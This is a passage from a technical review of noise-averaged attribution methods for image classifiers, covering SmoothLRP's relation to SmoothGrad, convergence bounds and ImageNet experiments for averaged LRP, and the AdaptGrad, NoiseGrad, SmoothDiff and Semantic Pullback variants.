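Starting from its own score, a noisy copy gives input $i$ the relevance $(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\partial_i f(x + \varepsilon)$, where $\partial_i$ is the derivative with respect to $x_i$. Its average splits into two parts:

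$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\partial_i f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = x_i\,\mathbb{E}\big[\partial_i f(x+\varepsilon)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\varepsilon_i\,\partial_i f(x+\varepsilon)\big].$$

The first expectation on the right is the SmoothGrad value, $\partial_i f_\sigma(x)$. For the second, Stein's identity applies to the function $\partial_i f$ in place of $f$ and turns the noise-weighted average into $\sigma^2$ times a derivative. The result is

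$$\mathbb{E}[R_i(x+\varepsilon)] = x_i\,\partial_i f_\sigma(x) + \sigma^2\,\partial_i^2 f_\sigma(x).$$

SmoothLRP with the 0-rule therefore equals the input times the smoothed gradient, plus the noise variance times the smoothed function's second derivative. This holds even though a ReLU network's gradient has jumps, because Stein's identity takes the derivative of the Gaussian density, not of the network.

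We can check the formula on a single ReLU, $f(x) = \max(0, x)$. At $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 1$, half the noisy copies of the input are negative and give zero, and the ReLU leaves the rest unchanged, so the average output is $1/\sqrt{2\pi} \approx 0.399$. In the formula, the first term is zero because the input is zero, and the second is the height of the Gaussian density at zero, which is also 0.399. The table shows the same calculation at other inputs.

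| Input $x$ | Plain LRP | Input times smoothed gradient | Second-derivative term | SmoothLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.159 | 0.242 | 0.083 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.841 | 0.242 | 1.083 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.954 | 0.054 | 2.008 |

The extra term matters most within about one standard deviation of the switching point. It is positive where the smoothed score curves upward as a function of a pixel's value and negative where it curves downward. A black pixel coded as zero can therefore receive relevance in the average, whereas plain gradient times input always gives it zero. This partly fixes the problem of black objects receiving no relevance, but the new value reflects curvature and does not indicate whether the pixel supported the class.

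The second-derivative term is also needed for conservation. In a bias-free ReLU network, the relevance map of each noisy copy sums to that copy's score, so the averaged map sums to $f_\sigma(x)$. The terms $x_i\,\partial_i f_\sigma(x)$ alone generally have a different sum, and the second-derivative terms account for the difference. Multiplying a finished SmoothGrad map by the clean image omits these, so the result generally doesn't sum to $f_\sigma(x)$.

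Multiplying by the noisy input also adds sampling error. For a linear model with weight $w_i$, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient from one noisy copy, but gradient times noisy input gives $w_i(x_i + \varepsilon_i)$ for each copy, and the average over $n$ copies has a standard error of $w_i\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. With a weight of 1, $\sigma = 0.1$ and 20 copies, a pixel whose true contribution is zero typically scores about 0.02 above or below zero.

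### Why other rules need a different analysis

The epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules also multiply something by the input, so their relevance has the form $R_i(x) = x_i\,m_i(x)$, where $m_i$ is the modified gradient before the final multiplication. Stein's identity still splits the average, provided the averages exist:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_i(x+\varepsilon)] = x_i\,\bar{m}_i(x) + \sigma^2\,\partial_i \bar{m}_i(x), \qquad \bar{m}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}[m_i(x+\varepsilon)].$$

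But $\bar{m}_i$ is no longer the derivative of the smoothed score, so the second term is not a second derivative of that score. In general, the $m_i$ are not the derivatives of any single function. The flat and box rules do not have this form, because neither multiplies by the pixel value alone.

The earlier two-layer example with $h_1 = 2x_1 - x_2$, $h_2 = x_2$ and $y = h_1 + h_2$ shows the difference. When all these values are positive, applying the z-plus rule in both layers gives $2x_1 - x_2$ to the first input and $x_2$ to the second. The modified gradient is therefore $(2 - x_2/x_1,\ 1)$. Its first component changes with $x_2$, but its second does not change with $x_1$, so it cannot be the gradient of a smooth function.

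Under some LRP rules, an input with no influence on the output can still receive relevance, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists as a general weakness of LRP. Averaging does not fix this, because the rule makes the same kind of error in every noisy copy. At $x = (1, 1)$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, the values stay positive in almost every copy, and both relevances average to 1, although $x_2$ has no effect on the output. Using more copies only makes the estimate of this wrong result more precise.

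### LRP as a product of matrices

Even without a smoothed function to describe the limit, we can study how many noisy copies the average needs. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2026) do this in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, first released in September 2025, by bounding how large relevance can become.

By the chain rule, the gradient of a network is a product of Jacobian matrices, one per layer, each holding the derivatives of that layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. LRP also multiplies one matrix per layer, but the entry for neuron $k$ and input $j$ is the fraction of $k$'s relevance that goes to $j$. For a neuron with inputs (1, 2) and weights (3, −1), the Jacobian row is (3, −1), and the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ replaces it with (2, −1). Multiplying the weights by ten changes the Jacobian row to (30, −10) but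 leaves the LRP row unchanged.

The analysis covers the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1 + \beta$, which the paper calls LRP-$\beta$. When $\beta = 0$, this is the z-plus rule. According to *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), Excitation Backprop, a separately developed attribution method, uses the same redistribution rule, so the result also applies to that method.

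A matrix's largest singular value is the most it can stretch a vector, so the product of these values limits how much a product of matrices can stretch one. Binder and colleagues derive such a limit for LRP-$\beta$, but it contains the square root of each layer's number of outputs, so a layer of 4,096 neurons would contribute a factor of at least 64. They therefore track the sums of positive and negative relevance separately. Starting from a total relevance of 1, after $t$ layers the positive relevances sum to at most $2^{t-1}(1+\beta)^t$, and the negative ones to at least $-2^{t-1}\beta(1+\beta)^{t-1}$.

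Neither limit contains the weights, but the corresponding limit for the gradient is proportional to the product of the norms, or sizes, of all the weight matrices. Agarwal and colleagues' sample-size theorem for SmoothGrad also depends on these norms, though indirectly, because the number of copies it requires is proportional to the square of the largest gradient length, $G$.

These limits do not depend on the weights, but they can still be large. A simpler argument gives tighter limits and shows how they grow. A neuron with relevance $v$ passes on at most $(1+\beta)|v|$ to its positive contributions and $\beta|v|$ to its negative ones, so the total absolute relevance grows by a factor of at most $1 + 2\beta$ per layer. At $\beta = 0$ it does not grow, and every value stays between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 1$ it can triple at each layer, so the limit on the total over the 16 weighted layers of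 VGG-16 is 43 million, compared with 3.2 billion from the published formulas.

The gradient's limit can be just as large. A common initialisation for ReLU networks draws weights with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs. In wide, square layers, this gives each weight matrix a norm of about 2.8, close to the factor of 3 for $\beta = 1$. *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (2016) recommends a fairly large $\beta$, such as 1, for sharper heatmaps, but $\beta = 0$ has a much stronger guarantee for averaging.

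### The number of copies the theory requires

Binder and colleagues turn limits on relevance into limits on sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality. If $n$ independent values all lie in an interval of width $r$, then

$$P\big(|\text{average} - \text{expected value}| \ge t\big) \le 2\,e^{-2nt^2/r^2}.$$

For $\beta = 0$ and a starting relevance of 1, $r = 1$. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $t = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, so the average for a single input value deviates by less than $t$ with 95 percent confidence.

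| Noisy copies | Guaranteed deviation of one value |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
| 18,400 | 0.01 |

These guarantees are too weak to be useful for a heatmap. The map sums to 1, so in a 224 by 224 colour photograph the average value is about 0.0000066. A guarantee of 0.30 would allow the relevance of one input value to be wrong by almost a third of the total for the image. It also covers only one value at a time. To cover all 150,528 together with the same confidence, the limit on the deviation for 20 copies rises to 0.62.

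Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it depends only on the possible range of the values, not on how much they vary. Bounding the error over the whole map gives a somewhat better result. Non-negative values that sum to 1 form a vector no longer than 1, so the expected squared length of the sampling error is at most $1/n$. For SmoothGrad, the corresponding limit is $G^2/n$. The z-plus rule therefore has a theoretical advantage, because it replaces the unknown gradient length $G$ with 1.

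The advantage is only in absolute terms. With 20 copies, the error could have a root-mean-square length of up to 0.22, while a map that spreads its relevance evenly over the photograph has a length of only 0.0026. Experiments are needed to determine whether the error is small relative to the map.

### Measuring convergence on ImageNet

Binder and colleagues used 1,000 ImageNet images and three pretrained networks: ResNet-50, the more recent convolutional network EfficientNet-V2-S, and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. For each image, they made two sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies, averaged the maps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages. This let them compare convergence without needing to know the true expected map, since a smaller distance means faster convergence.

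They altered the images in two ways. The first added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which for ImageNet-normalised pixels is a noise level of about 21 percent, just above the range Smilkov and colleagues recommend. The second made random photometric changes to brightness, contrast, saturation and hue.

The table gives the median distance for the gradient divided by the median distance for LRP, so LRP does better where the value is above 1. Each range covers the three set sizes. The normalised columns use maps scaled to length 1 before the comparison. All the figures come from the supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*.

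| Network | Gaussian, $\beta = 0$, not normalised | Gaussian, $\beta = 0$ | Gaussian, $\beta = 1$ | Photometric, $\beta = 0$ | Photometric, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 434–463 | 1.1–1.2 | 0.5 | 2.0–2.1 | 1.5 |
| EfficientNet-V2-S | 1,549–1,673 | 1.8–2.0 | 0.7–0.8 | 3.0–3.1 | 2.4–2.5 |
| Swin-V2-Tiny | 10,757–12,004 | 1.7–1.8 | 0.7–0.8 | 3.8–4.2 | 1.6–1.8 |

The huge ratios without normalisation partly reflect the scale of the maps. For example, multiplying the weights of a network's last layer by ten leaves its ranking of the classes unchanged but makes every gradient, and every distance between gradient averages, ten times as large. LRP that starts from 1 does not change, so the ratio would rise tenfold even though both heatmaps would look the same.

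The normalised ratios are more informative, and they are modest. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of copies, so a ratio of 2 means LRP needs roughly a quarter as many copies as the gradient for the same relative error. The z-plus rule achieved this on EfficientNet with Gaussian noise, but its advantage on ResNet-50 was slight. With $\beta = 1$, the gradient converged faster on all three networks, and on ResNet-50 LRP would need about four times as many copies. LRP did better under photometric changes, but SmoothGrad and SmoothLRP use Gaussian noise.

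The September 2025 version was more favourable to LRP. With Gaussian noise, its normalised ratios were about 2 to 5 for $\beta = 0$, and 1.0 to 1.3 for $\beta = 1$ on ResNet-50. The ratios against gradient times input under the same noise hardly changed between versions, which suggests that the revision affected the measurement of the plain gradient more than that of LRP. The later figures should replace the earlier ones.

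LRP had a clear advantage over gradient times input. With Gaussian noise and normalised maps, the ratios were 5.5 to 8.2 for $\beta = 0$ and 2.4 to 3.5 for $\beta = 1$. Since these ratios use the same LRP distances as the table, gradient times input must have converged much more slowly than the gradient itself. On ResNet-50, its averages were about five to seven times as far apart as the gradient's. Multiplying by a noisy input adds sampling error even in a linear model, which probably explains some of the difference.

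### The gamma rule

The theorem for the gamma rule has two conditions. First, $\gamma$ must be greater than 1, which excludes the default of 0.25 in Zennit's EpsilonGammaBox. Second, the sum of a neuron's negative contributions must be at most $\sqrt{\gamma}$ times the sum of its positive ones in magnitude. In a plain ReLU network without biases, every active neuron meets the second condition because its positive contributions outweigh its negative ones. In networks with skip connections, or with activation functions that let negative sums through, a neuron can violate this condition and still pass on relevance.

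The experiments used $\gamma = 100$ and $\gamma = 1000$, and convergence was often poor. With $\gamma = 1000$, Gaussian noise and normalised maps, the ratio was 1.1 on ResNet-50 but 0.1 to 0.2 on the other two networks, where the gradient's averages were therefore at least five times as close together as LRP's. On EfficientNet, even the ratio without normalisation fell from 0.9 with 25 copies to 0.4 with 100. If the gradient's distance halved with four times as many copies, as sampling error normally does, LRP's distance did not shrink. A few copies with extreme relevance would produce this pattern, since a larger set is more likely to include such a copy.

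Such extremes come from the near-zero denominators already described for residual networks. Binder and colleagues prevent them with a variant called lifted gamma. For each neuron, it raises $\gamma$ where necessary to the square of the ratio of negative to positive contributions, which is exactly the value that satisfies the theorem's second condition. For example, if the positive contributions sum to 1 and the negative ones to −101, the ordinary rule with $\gamma = 100$ divides by zero. The lifted rule uses $\gamma = 10{,}201$ for that neuron. The formula implies that the denominator, divided by $\gamma$, never falls below three quarters of the sum of the positive contributions.

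With Gaussian noise, the lifted rule raised the normalised ratio on Swin-V2-Tiny to between 2.1 and 2.3. On ResNet-50 it matched the z-plus rule, as expected of a gamma rule with such large $\gamma$. It only partly fixed the problem on EfficientNet, where the ratio for $\gamma = 100$ fell from 1.4 with 25 copies to 0.6 with 100 copies.

### Composites and the meaning of fast convergence

The theorems and experiments both apply one kind of rule throughout the network, whereas practitioners usually use composites. Part of the argument still holds for EpsilonPlusFlat. The z-plus and flat rules divide each neuron's relevance into non-negative shares that sum to at most 1, so the convolutional layers cannot increase the total absolute relevance. Any explosion must start in the fully connected layers, where the epsilon rule divides by sums that may be close to zero. VGG-16 has three such layers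 and ResNet-50 has only one. Comparing the noisy copies by the total absolute relevance entering the convolutional layers would therefore reveal an unstable copy before its map is included in the average.

EpsilonGammaBox has no comparable guarantee. In a plain ReLU network without biases, a gamma layer can multiply the total absolute relevance by up to $(2+\gamma)/\gamma$, which is 1.02 for $\gamma = 100$ but 9 for the default of 0.25. The worst case requires contributions that almost cancel. Neurons in that state have activations near zero and usually receive little relevance from above, so the actual growth should be far smaller. Neither the work of Binder and colleagues nor the other theory discussed here includes a measurement of convergence for this composite.

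Fast convergence can have an undesirable cause. Under the z-plus rule, every layer's matrix has non-negative entries, and multiplying many such matrices tends to erase differences in the starting relevance. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 60 percent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 40 percent to the second, and the second neuron does the reverse. Starting all the relevance at one neuron or the other gives maps that differ by 0.2 per input after one layer, but by only 0.0003 after five. Changing the class or adding noise that alters the relevance in the upper layers then has little effect on the final map. This is consistent with the nearly identical cat and dog maps that Kohlbrenner and colleagues obtained from the alpha-beta rule, and parameter-randomisation tests are designed to detect this kind of insensitivity.

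## Other ways to draw the noise or compute the average

SmoothGrad adds equally strong noise to every input value and computes a full gradient for each noisy copy of the input. SmoothLRP uses the same approach, which four later methods change. AdaptGrad gives each input value its own noise scale, and NoiseGrad adds the noise to the network's weights. SmoothDiff replaces most of the sampling with averages taken inside the network. Semantic Pullbacks soften the backward pass, with or without noise on the input.

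### AdaptGrad: weaker noise near the limits of the range

In *AdaptGrad* (2025), Zhou, Ma and colleagues attribute part of the speckle left in SmoothGrad maps to noisy values outside the range of real data. An earlier version of the paper, *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), tested 50 noisy copies of each of 1,000 ImageNet images at a noise level of 20 percent. It found that 12.6 percent of the noisy values fell outside the range, with some in every image.

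AdaptGrad scales the noise for each input value to its distance from the nearer limit:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(x_i - x_{\min},\; x_{\max} - x_i)}{\sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)}$$

Here $c$ is a confidence level, and $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$, the inverse error function, converts it into a number of standard deviations. At the recommended $c = 0.95$ the denominator is 2.24, so the noise crosses the nearer limit in 1.25 percent of copies. The usual denominator for 95 percent is 1.96, so the formula is somewhat stricter than a 95 percent confidence level usually requires.

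The table compares the two methods for four pixel values, with standard deviations as a percentage of the range.

| Pixel value | SmoothGrad noise | Copies out of range | AdaptGrad noise | Copies out of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| A tenth of the way to white | 20% | 31% | 4.5% | 1.25% |
| A quarter of the way | 20% | 11% | 11% | 1.25% |
| Mid-grey | 20% | 1.2% | 22% | 2.5% |

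AdaptGrad also reduces the total amount of noise. If pixel values are spread evenly over the range, its noisy copies are as far from the original as SmoothGrad's are at a noise level of 13 percent. A comparison with SmoothGrad at 20 percent therefore cannot separate the benefit of staying in range from the effect of weaker noise, and SmoothGrad at 13 percent would be a better control.

Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on VGG-16, Inception v3 and ResNet50, mainly by sparseness, which is high when a few pixels hold most of a map's total. On VGG-16, the plain gradient scored 0.542, SmoothGrad 0.533 and AdaptGrad 0.561. AdaptGrad also beat SmoothGrad in the other 14 combinations of network and base method. The base methods included gradient times input and integrated gradients. A sparse map can still highlight the wrong pixels, so these scores support the claim that AdaptGrad produces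 cleaner maps, but not that it explains the networks better.

They also ran two checks on a small network trained on MNIST, where AdaptGrad behaved almost like the plain gradient. One tested whether a constant shift in the data changes the explanation. The gradient scored 0.348, AdaptGrad 0.348 and SmoothGrad 0.363. This follows from AdaptGrad's formula, because most pixels in a handwritten digit are pure black and get no noise. AdaptGrad is therefore a poor choice for line drawings, scanned text and other images whose pixels are mostly at the minimum or maximum value.

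AdaptGrad's noise scales are fixed for any one image, so it still estimates the gradient of a smoothed function. Because the scales, and therefore the smoothed function, change from image to image, some of the difference between two images' maps may come from the noise.

AdaptGrad works with any LRP composite because it changes only the noisy copies. *SmoothLRP* (2021) defines the averaged relevance with independent noise of equal variance on every input, and AdaptGrad only makes those variances unequal. It should suit the box rule in particular, which can assign relevance with the wrong sign when noise pushes a pixel past its bounds. Zennit's SmoothGrad attributor accepts a single noise level, so the change belongs in the hand-written loop shown earlier for clipping, where one line replaces the definition of `sigma`:

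```python
sigma = torch.minimum(data - low, high - data) / 2.24
```

This line uses separate bounds for each colour channel. If all channels shared the range −2.12 to 2.64 for ImageNet-normalised images, a red value of 2.25, the maximum for that channel, would still get noise, and half of the noisy values would be above that maximum.

### NoiseGrad and FusionGrad: noise on the weights

*NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) perturbs the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies each weight by its own random factor, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$, then computes a map of the clean image for each perturbed network and averages the maps. FusionGrad perturbs both the weights and the image. It runs each of $N$ perturbed networks on each of $M$ noisy images, which takes $NM$ backward passes.

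Input noise and weight noise affect a neuron differently. Suppose a neuron has inputs (1, 2) and weights (3, −1). Adding noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each input gives the weighted sum a variance of $(3^2 + 1^2)\sigma^2 = 10\sigma^2$. Multiplying each weight by a random factor of standard deviation $\sigma$ instead gives $(3^2 \cdot 1^2 + 1^2 \cdot 2^2)\sigma^2 = 13\sigma^2$, because each weight's noise is multiplied by the input it acts on. If the first input falls to zero, the variance stays at $10\sigma^2$ for input noise but drops to $4\sigma^2$ for weight noise. In the first layer, weight noise therefore acts like input noise proportional to each pixel's value, except that every neuron receives a different noisy image. Weight noise also adds fresh noise at each deeper layer, whereas input noise reaches those layers only through the ones below.

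SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of one network's score averaged over nearby images, while NoiseGrad estimates the gradient, at one image, of the score averaged over nearby networks. Averaging over other networks is harder to justify than averaging over other images if a user wants to know why one particular network made a mistake. Mehrpanah and colleagues class SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad as methods that use a perturbation distribution to replace the network with a smooth surrogate, and LRP as a method that obtains a surrogate by modifying the network's structure.

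Bykov and colleagues found that input noise of 10 to 20 percent causes a large drop in accuracy, so many noisy copies must cross the decision boundary, the border between inputs that the network assigns to different classes. They hypothesised that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from the steep region around this border. They tried weight noise because it can have a similar effect by moving the border towards the image.

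This led to the rule of increasing the noise scale $\sigma$ until accuracy has lost 5 percent of its margin over chance. A ten-class network with 90 percent accuracy has a margin of 80 points, so $\sigma$ stops increasing when accuracy falls to 86 percent. In the paper's tests on several architectures, the maps located the object better as the noise grew towards this point and worse beyond it. That fits the hypothesis, but also any account in which some smoothing helps and too much destroys the signal. For FusionGrad, the main text recommends halving both noise scales, while the appendix sets the input noise to 10 percent and adjusts the weight noise until the combined loss is 5 percent.

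In their main experiment, Bykov and colleagues pasted MNIST digits onto small photographs chosen at random, so that the background carried no information about the digit. They trained a nine-layer residual network on these images and used absolute gradients to explain its output for 256 test images.

| Method | Localisation (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Largest change under small perturbations (lower is better) | Sparseness |
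|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

Localisation is the share of the 256 highest-scoring pixels that lie in the 16 by 16 box around the digit. The box covers a quarter of the image, so a random map would score 0.25. Most of the improvement in localisation comes from averaging of any kind, and moving the noise from the input to the weights adds only 0.009. NoiseGrad is clearly more stable, with a largest change well under half of SmoothGrad's.

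The advantage is less consistent on photographs. Bykov and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on 250 ImageNet images and report that, on most criteria, at least one of their methods beat SmoothGrad. But Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, compared FusionGrad and SmoothGrad on 1,000 ImageNet images with ResNet50 and found them nearly level on three of five measures. FusionGrad was better at predicting how perturbations change the output, with an error of 58.5 against 66.9, but its maps were less stable, with a largest change of 0.86 against 0.64. This reverses the stability result from the digit experiment.

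Weight noise also takes more computation per sample. VGG-16 has about 138 million weights, so each draw needs about 900 times as many random numbers as noise on a photograph. One network can also process many noisy images in a batch, whereas every perturbed network needs its own weights. Bykov and colleagues found ten samples sufficient for the scores, although their example heatmaps kept improving up to about 25.

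NoiseGrad can wrap LRP, and the NoiseGrad paper lists LRP with the gamma rule among the methods used. However, its scores on the four criteria cover only gradients, integrated gradients and GradientSHAP, a sampled relative of integrated gradients. One advantage for LRP is that the image stays free of noise, so no pixel leaves the bounds of the box rule. In Zennit, a user has to perturb a copy of the model before entering the attributor's `with` block, because inside the block the canonizers have already merged batch normalisation into the convolutions, and the noise would act on the merged weights.

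### SmoothDiff: averaging inside the network

*Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations* (Hill, McKee and colleagues, 2025) estimates the same quantity as SmoothGrad, the gradient of the smoothed function, but in a different way. Its method, SmoothDiff, splits the expected gradient into expected Jacobians, one per layer, and deals only with the nonlinear layers, since those cause shattered gradients.

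For a ReLU network with weight matrices $W_1$ to $W_L$, the gradient at one noisy copy is

$$W_L\, D_{L-1}\, W_{L-1} \cdots D_1\, W_1,$$

where each $D$ is a diagonal matrix of gates, with 1 for every neuron that is on and 0 for every neuron that is off. The weights are the same for every copy and only the gates change. Taking the average layer by layer gives

$$W_L\, \mathbb{E}[D_{L-1}]\, W_{L-1} \cdots \mathbb{E}[D_1]\, W_1.$$

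An expected gate is the probability that a neuron is on when the input is noisy. If the neuron's weighted sum is roughly Gaussian across noisy copies, with mean $z$ and standard deviation $s$, this probability is $\Phi(z/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Counting how often the neuron is on during a few noisy forward passes also gives an estimate. Once the gates are known, one backward pass produces the whole map.

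With a single hidden layer, the method is exact. For example, for the two-ReLU function $\max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 0.01)$ at $x = 0.005$ with $\sigma = 0.01$, the expected gates are 0.69 and 0.31, so the slope is $0.69 - 2 \times 0.31 = 0.07$. SmoothGrad's average approaches this value as the number of noisy copies grows. The two gates depend on the same noise, but this doesn't affect the result because no path passes through both.

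With more layers, each path passes through several gates, and the average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the gates are uncorrelated. They rarely are, because the same noise affects them all. A doubled ReLU, $\max(0, \max(0, x))$, is the extreme case. It computes the same function as a single ReLU. At $x = 0$, its two gates switch together and are each on half the time, so the true smoothed slope is 0.5, but multiplying the averages gives 0.25.

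The error can also go the other way. In $\max(0,\, 0.01 - \max(0, x))$, the outer gate is off for nearly every $x$ that turns the inner one on. At $x = 0$ with $\sigma = 0.1$, the true smoothed slope is −0.04, while the product of averages gives −0.27. These examples were chosen to make the error large, and in a large network such errors may partly cancel across the many paths.

More sampling does not remove this error, whereas SmoothGrad's error shrinks with more copies. Which method is closer to the true average depends on how many copies SmoothGrad uses. In the doubled ReLU, the slope in each copy is 0 or 1, so four copies give SmoothGrad a standard error of 0.25, as large as the factorised method's error. If correlations caused an error of only 0.01, SmoothGrad would need 2,500 copies to match it.

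Hill and colleagues report that SmoothDiff is more than 100 times faster than SmoothGrad. SmoothDiff needs at least one forward and one backward pass, so it can be that much faster only when SmoothGrad averages over more than 100 noisy copies. With Zennit's default of 20 copies, the speedup is at most about 20-fold. SmoothDiff is therefore most useful for computing a well-converged map, or maps for a whole dataset.

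Like LRP, SmoothDiff runs one backward pass with a changed step in certain layers. The table shows the fraction of the backward signal that a ReLU neuron passes on, with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ for the epsilon rule and $s = 0.5$ for the expected gate.

| Weighted sum $z$ | Ordinary gradient | Epsilon rule | Expected gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
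| 2 | 1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The epsilon rule and the expected gate both soften the jump at zero, but only the expected gate can pass signal through a neuron that is off. It does so if the noise is strong enough that it might switch the neuron on, and it can then recover part of a contribution that saturation hides.

SmoothDiff also lacks implementation invariance, as LRP does. A method has this property if two networks that compute the same function always get the same map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that SmoothGrad has it, but the doubled ReLU shows that averaging layer by layer loses it.

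The shortcut does not transfer directly to SmoothLRP. It works for gradients because linear layers have constant Jacobians, so it needs only one average per neuron. Under most LRP rules, the shares in a linear layer depend on the activations, so they change with every noisy copy. The same approach would need an average share for every connection, more than 100 million in VGG-16's first fully connected layer alone, and would still ignore correlations between layers.

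### Semantic Pullbacks: softened gates, with and without noise

Satkiewicz and colleagues derive similar soft gates in another way. Most networks can be written as $f(x) = W(x)\,x$, where the matrix $W(x)$ depends on the input and has an extra column for the biases. Their explanation, the pullback, is the row of $W(x)$ for the chosen class, and it ignores how $W(x)$ changes with $x$. The pullback equals the gradient for ReLU and max pooling, but the two differ for smooth activations. For example, the SiLU function multiplies $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$, and at $z = 1$ the pullback passes on 0.73 of the signal while the gradient passes on 0.93.

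SoftPullback is a saliency map computed by softening the backward pass of a ReLU network and leaving the forward pass unchanged. In the backward pass, a gradual gate such as $\Phi(z/\tau)$ replaces the ReLU's on-off gate, and max pooling spreads the signal over its window instead of sending all of it to the largest input. Computing the map takes about one backward pass.

Like SmoothDiff, they justify soft gates as averages of on-off gates over a neighbourhood, and they assume that neurons vary independently. But they use the same temperature $\tau$ of 0.6 for every ReLU instead of working out how much each neuron's sum varies, so the map does not correspond to any particular noise level on the input. They consider the independence assumption less plausible for transformers and do not soften the attention layers.

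A soft ReLU gate would add little to an LRP composite. LRP rules act on the linear layers and pass relevance through activations unchanged. In a plain ReLU network, a neuron that is off has an activation of zero, so the 0, epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules give it no relevance for a soft gate to pass on. For neurons that are on, the gate would only remove relevance. Softened max pooling suits LRP better, because Zennit's composites use the ordinary gradient for max pooling, and a soft version whose shares sum to 1 would still conserve relevance.

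Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with soft pullbacks in four procedures: the plain map, SmoothGrad, FusionGrad and an iterative method that repeatedly moves the image in the direction of the map. They tested each procedure on ResNet50, VGG11 and the transformer PVT, using five measures. Pullbacks did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons and gradients in seven, while the other seven were inconclusive. The benefit was more consistent on the two convolutional networks, where pullbacks did better in 33 of 40 comparisons, than on the transformer, where they did better in 13 of 20.

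These experiments also show whether combining a modified backward pass with noise averaging works better than using either alone. The table gives mean scores on ResNet50. SmoothPullback is the average of soft pullbacks over noisy images.

| Measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | SoftPullback | SmoothPullback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity, the error in predicting the effect of perturbations (lower is better) | 83.3 | 66.9 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
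| Focus, the share of the map on images of the right class in a mosaic (higher is better) | 0.634 | 0.640 | 0.746 | 0.713 |
| Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | 0.241 | 0.331 | 0.389 | 0.326 |
| Monotonicity correlation (higher is better) | 0.275 | 0.364 | 0.420 | 0.352 |
| Largest change under small perturbations (lower is better) | 0.952 | 0.639 | 0.119 | 0.220 |

Adding noise improved the gradient on all five measures but worsened the soft pullback on all five. Each of the five losses is more than three times its standard error, even if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. On this network, then, the soft pullback alone did better than SmoothPullback, and its single pass took the least computation. Smoothing and pullbacks look more like substitutes than complements, since both average over gates that might switch. Satkiewicz and colleagues call them complementary,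 and SmoothPullback does clearly beat SmoothGrad on three measures.

The settings may explain part of the loss. The temperature was 0.6 both with and without noise, so SmoothPullback smooths twice, and a sharper gate might suit noisy inputs better. Random sampling also makes two maps of the same image differ, which worsens SmoothPullback's result in the last row.

The maps remained sensitive to the class after softening. Losing this sensitivity is a known risk of LRP rules that favour positive contributions. The average similarity between the map for the target class and the map for another class chosen at random was 0.03 for the gradient and 0.06 for SoftPullback.

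A soft pullback differs from LRP relevance because it neither multiplies by the input nor conserves relevance, so the result does not settle whether SmoothLRP improves on LRP. But it weakens the assumption that noise must help LRP because it helps the plain gradient. The epsilon and gamma rules already soften the same jumps, so a user of SmoothLRP should also score the LRP composite without noise.

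## Visual comparisons and user preferences

The first evidence for both SmoothGrad and SmoothLRP came from people looking at heatmaps. Averaging made both kinds of map cleaner, though the change was much smaller for LRP. Later studies tested whether noise-averaged maps help people understand a network or make better decisions, with mixed results.

### The 2017 comparison of gradient methods

Smilkov and colleagues compared SmoothGrad with the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation on Inception v3. They had no correct answer to score the maps against, so they judged them by eye on two criteria. A map was visually coherent if its highlights fell on the object and not the background. A method was discriminative if its maps distinguished between objects in the same image. For a photograph of a monkey and a spoon, the "monkey" map should concentrate on the monkey and the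 "spoon" map on the spoon.

Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from the plain gradient and integrated gradients. Choosing images at random guards against picking flattering examples, but they judged their own method and did not report how often each method was best.

Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but sometimes failed, especially on images with a uniform background. SmoothGrad made the most difference on these uniform-background images. Smilkov and colleagues could not explain this, but suggested that noise may affect the network's sensitivity to some textures more than others. If so, only part of the sharpening comes from smoothing the fluctuating derivatives that motivated the method.

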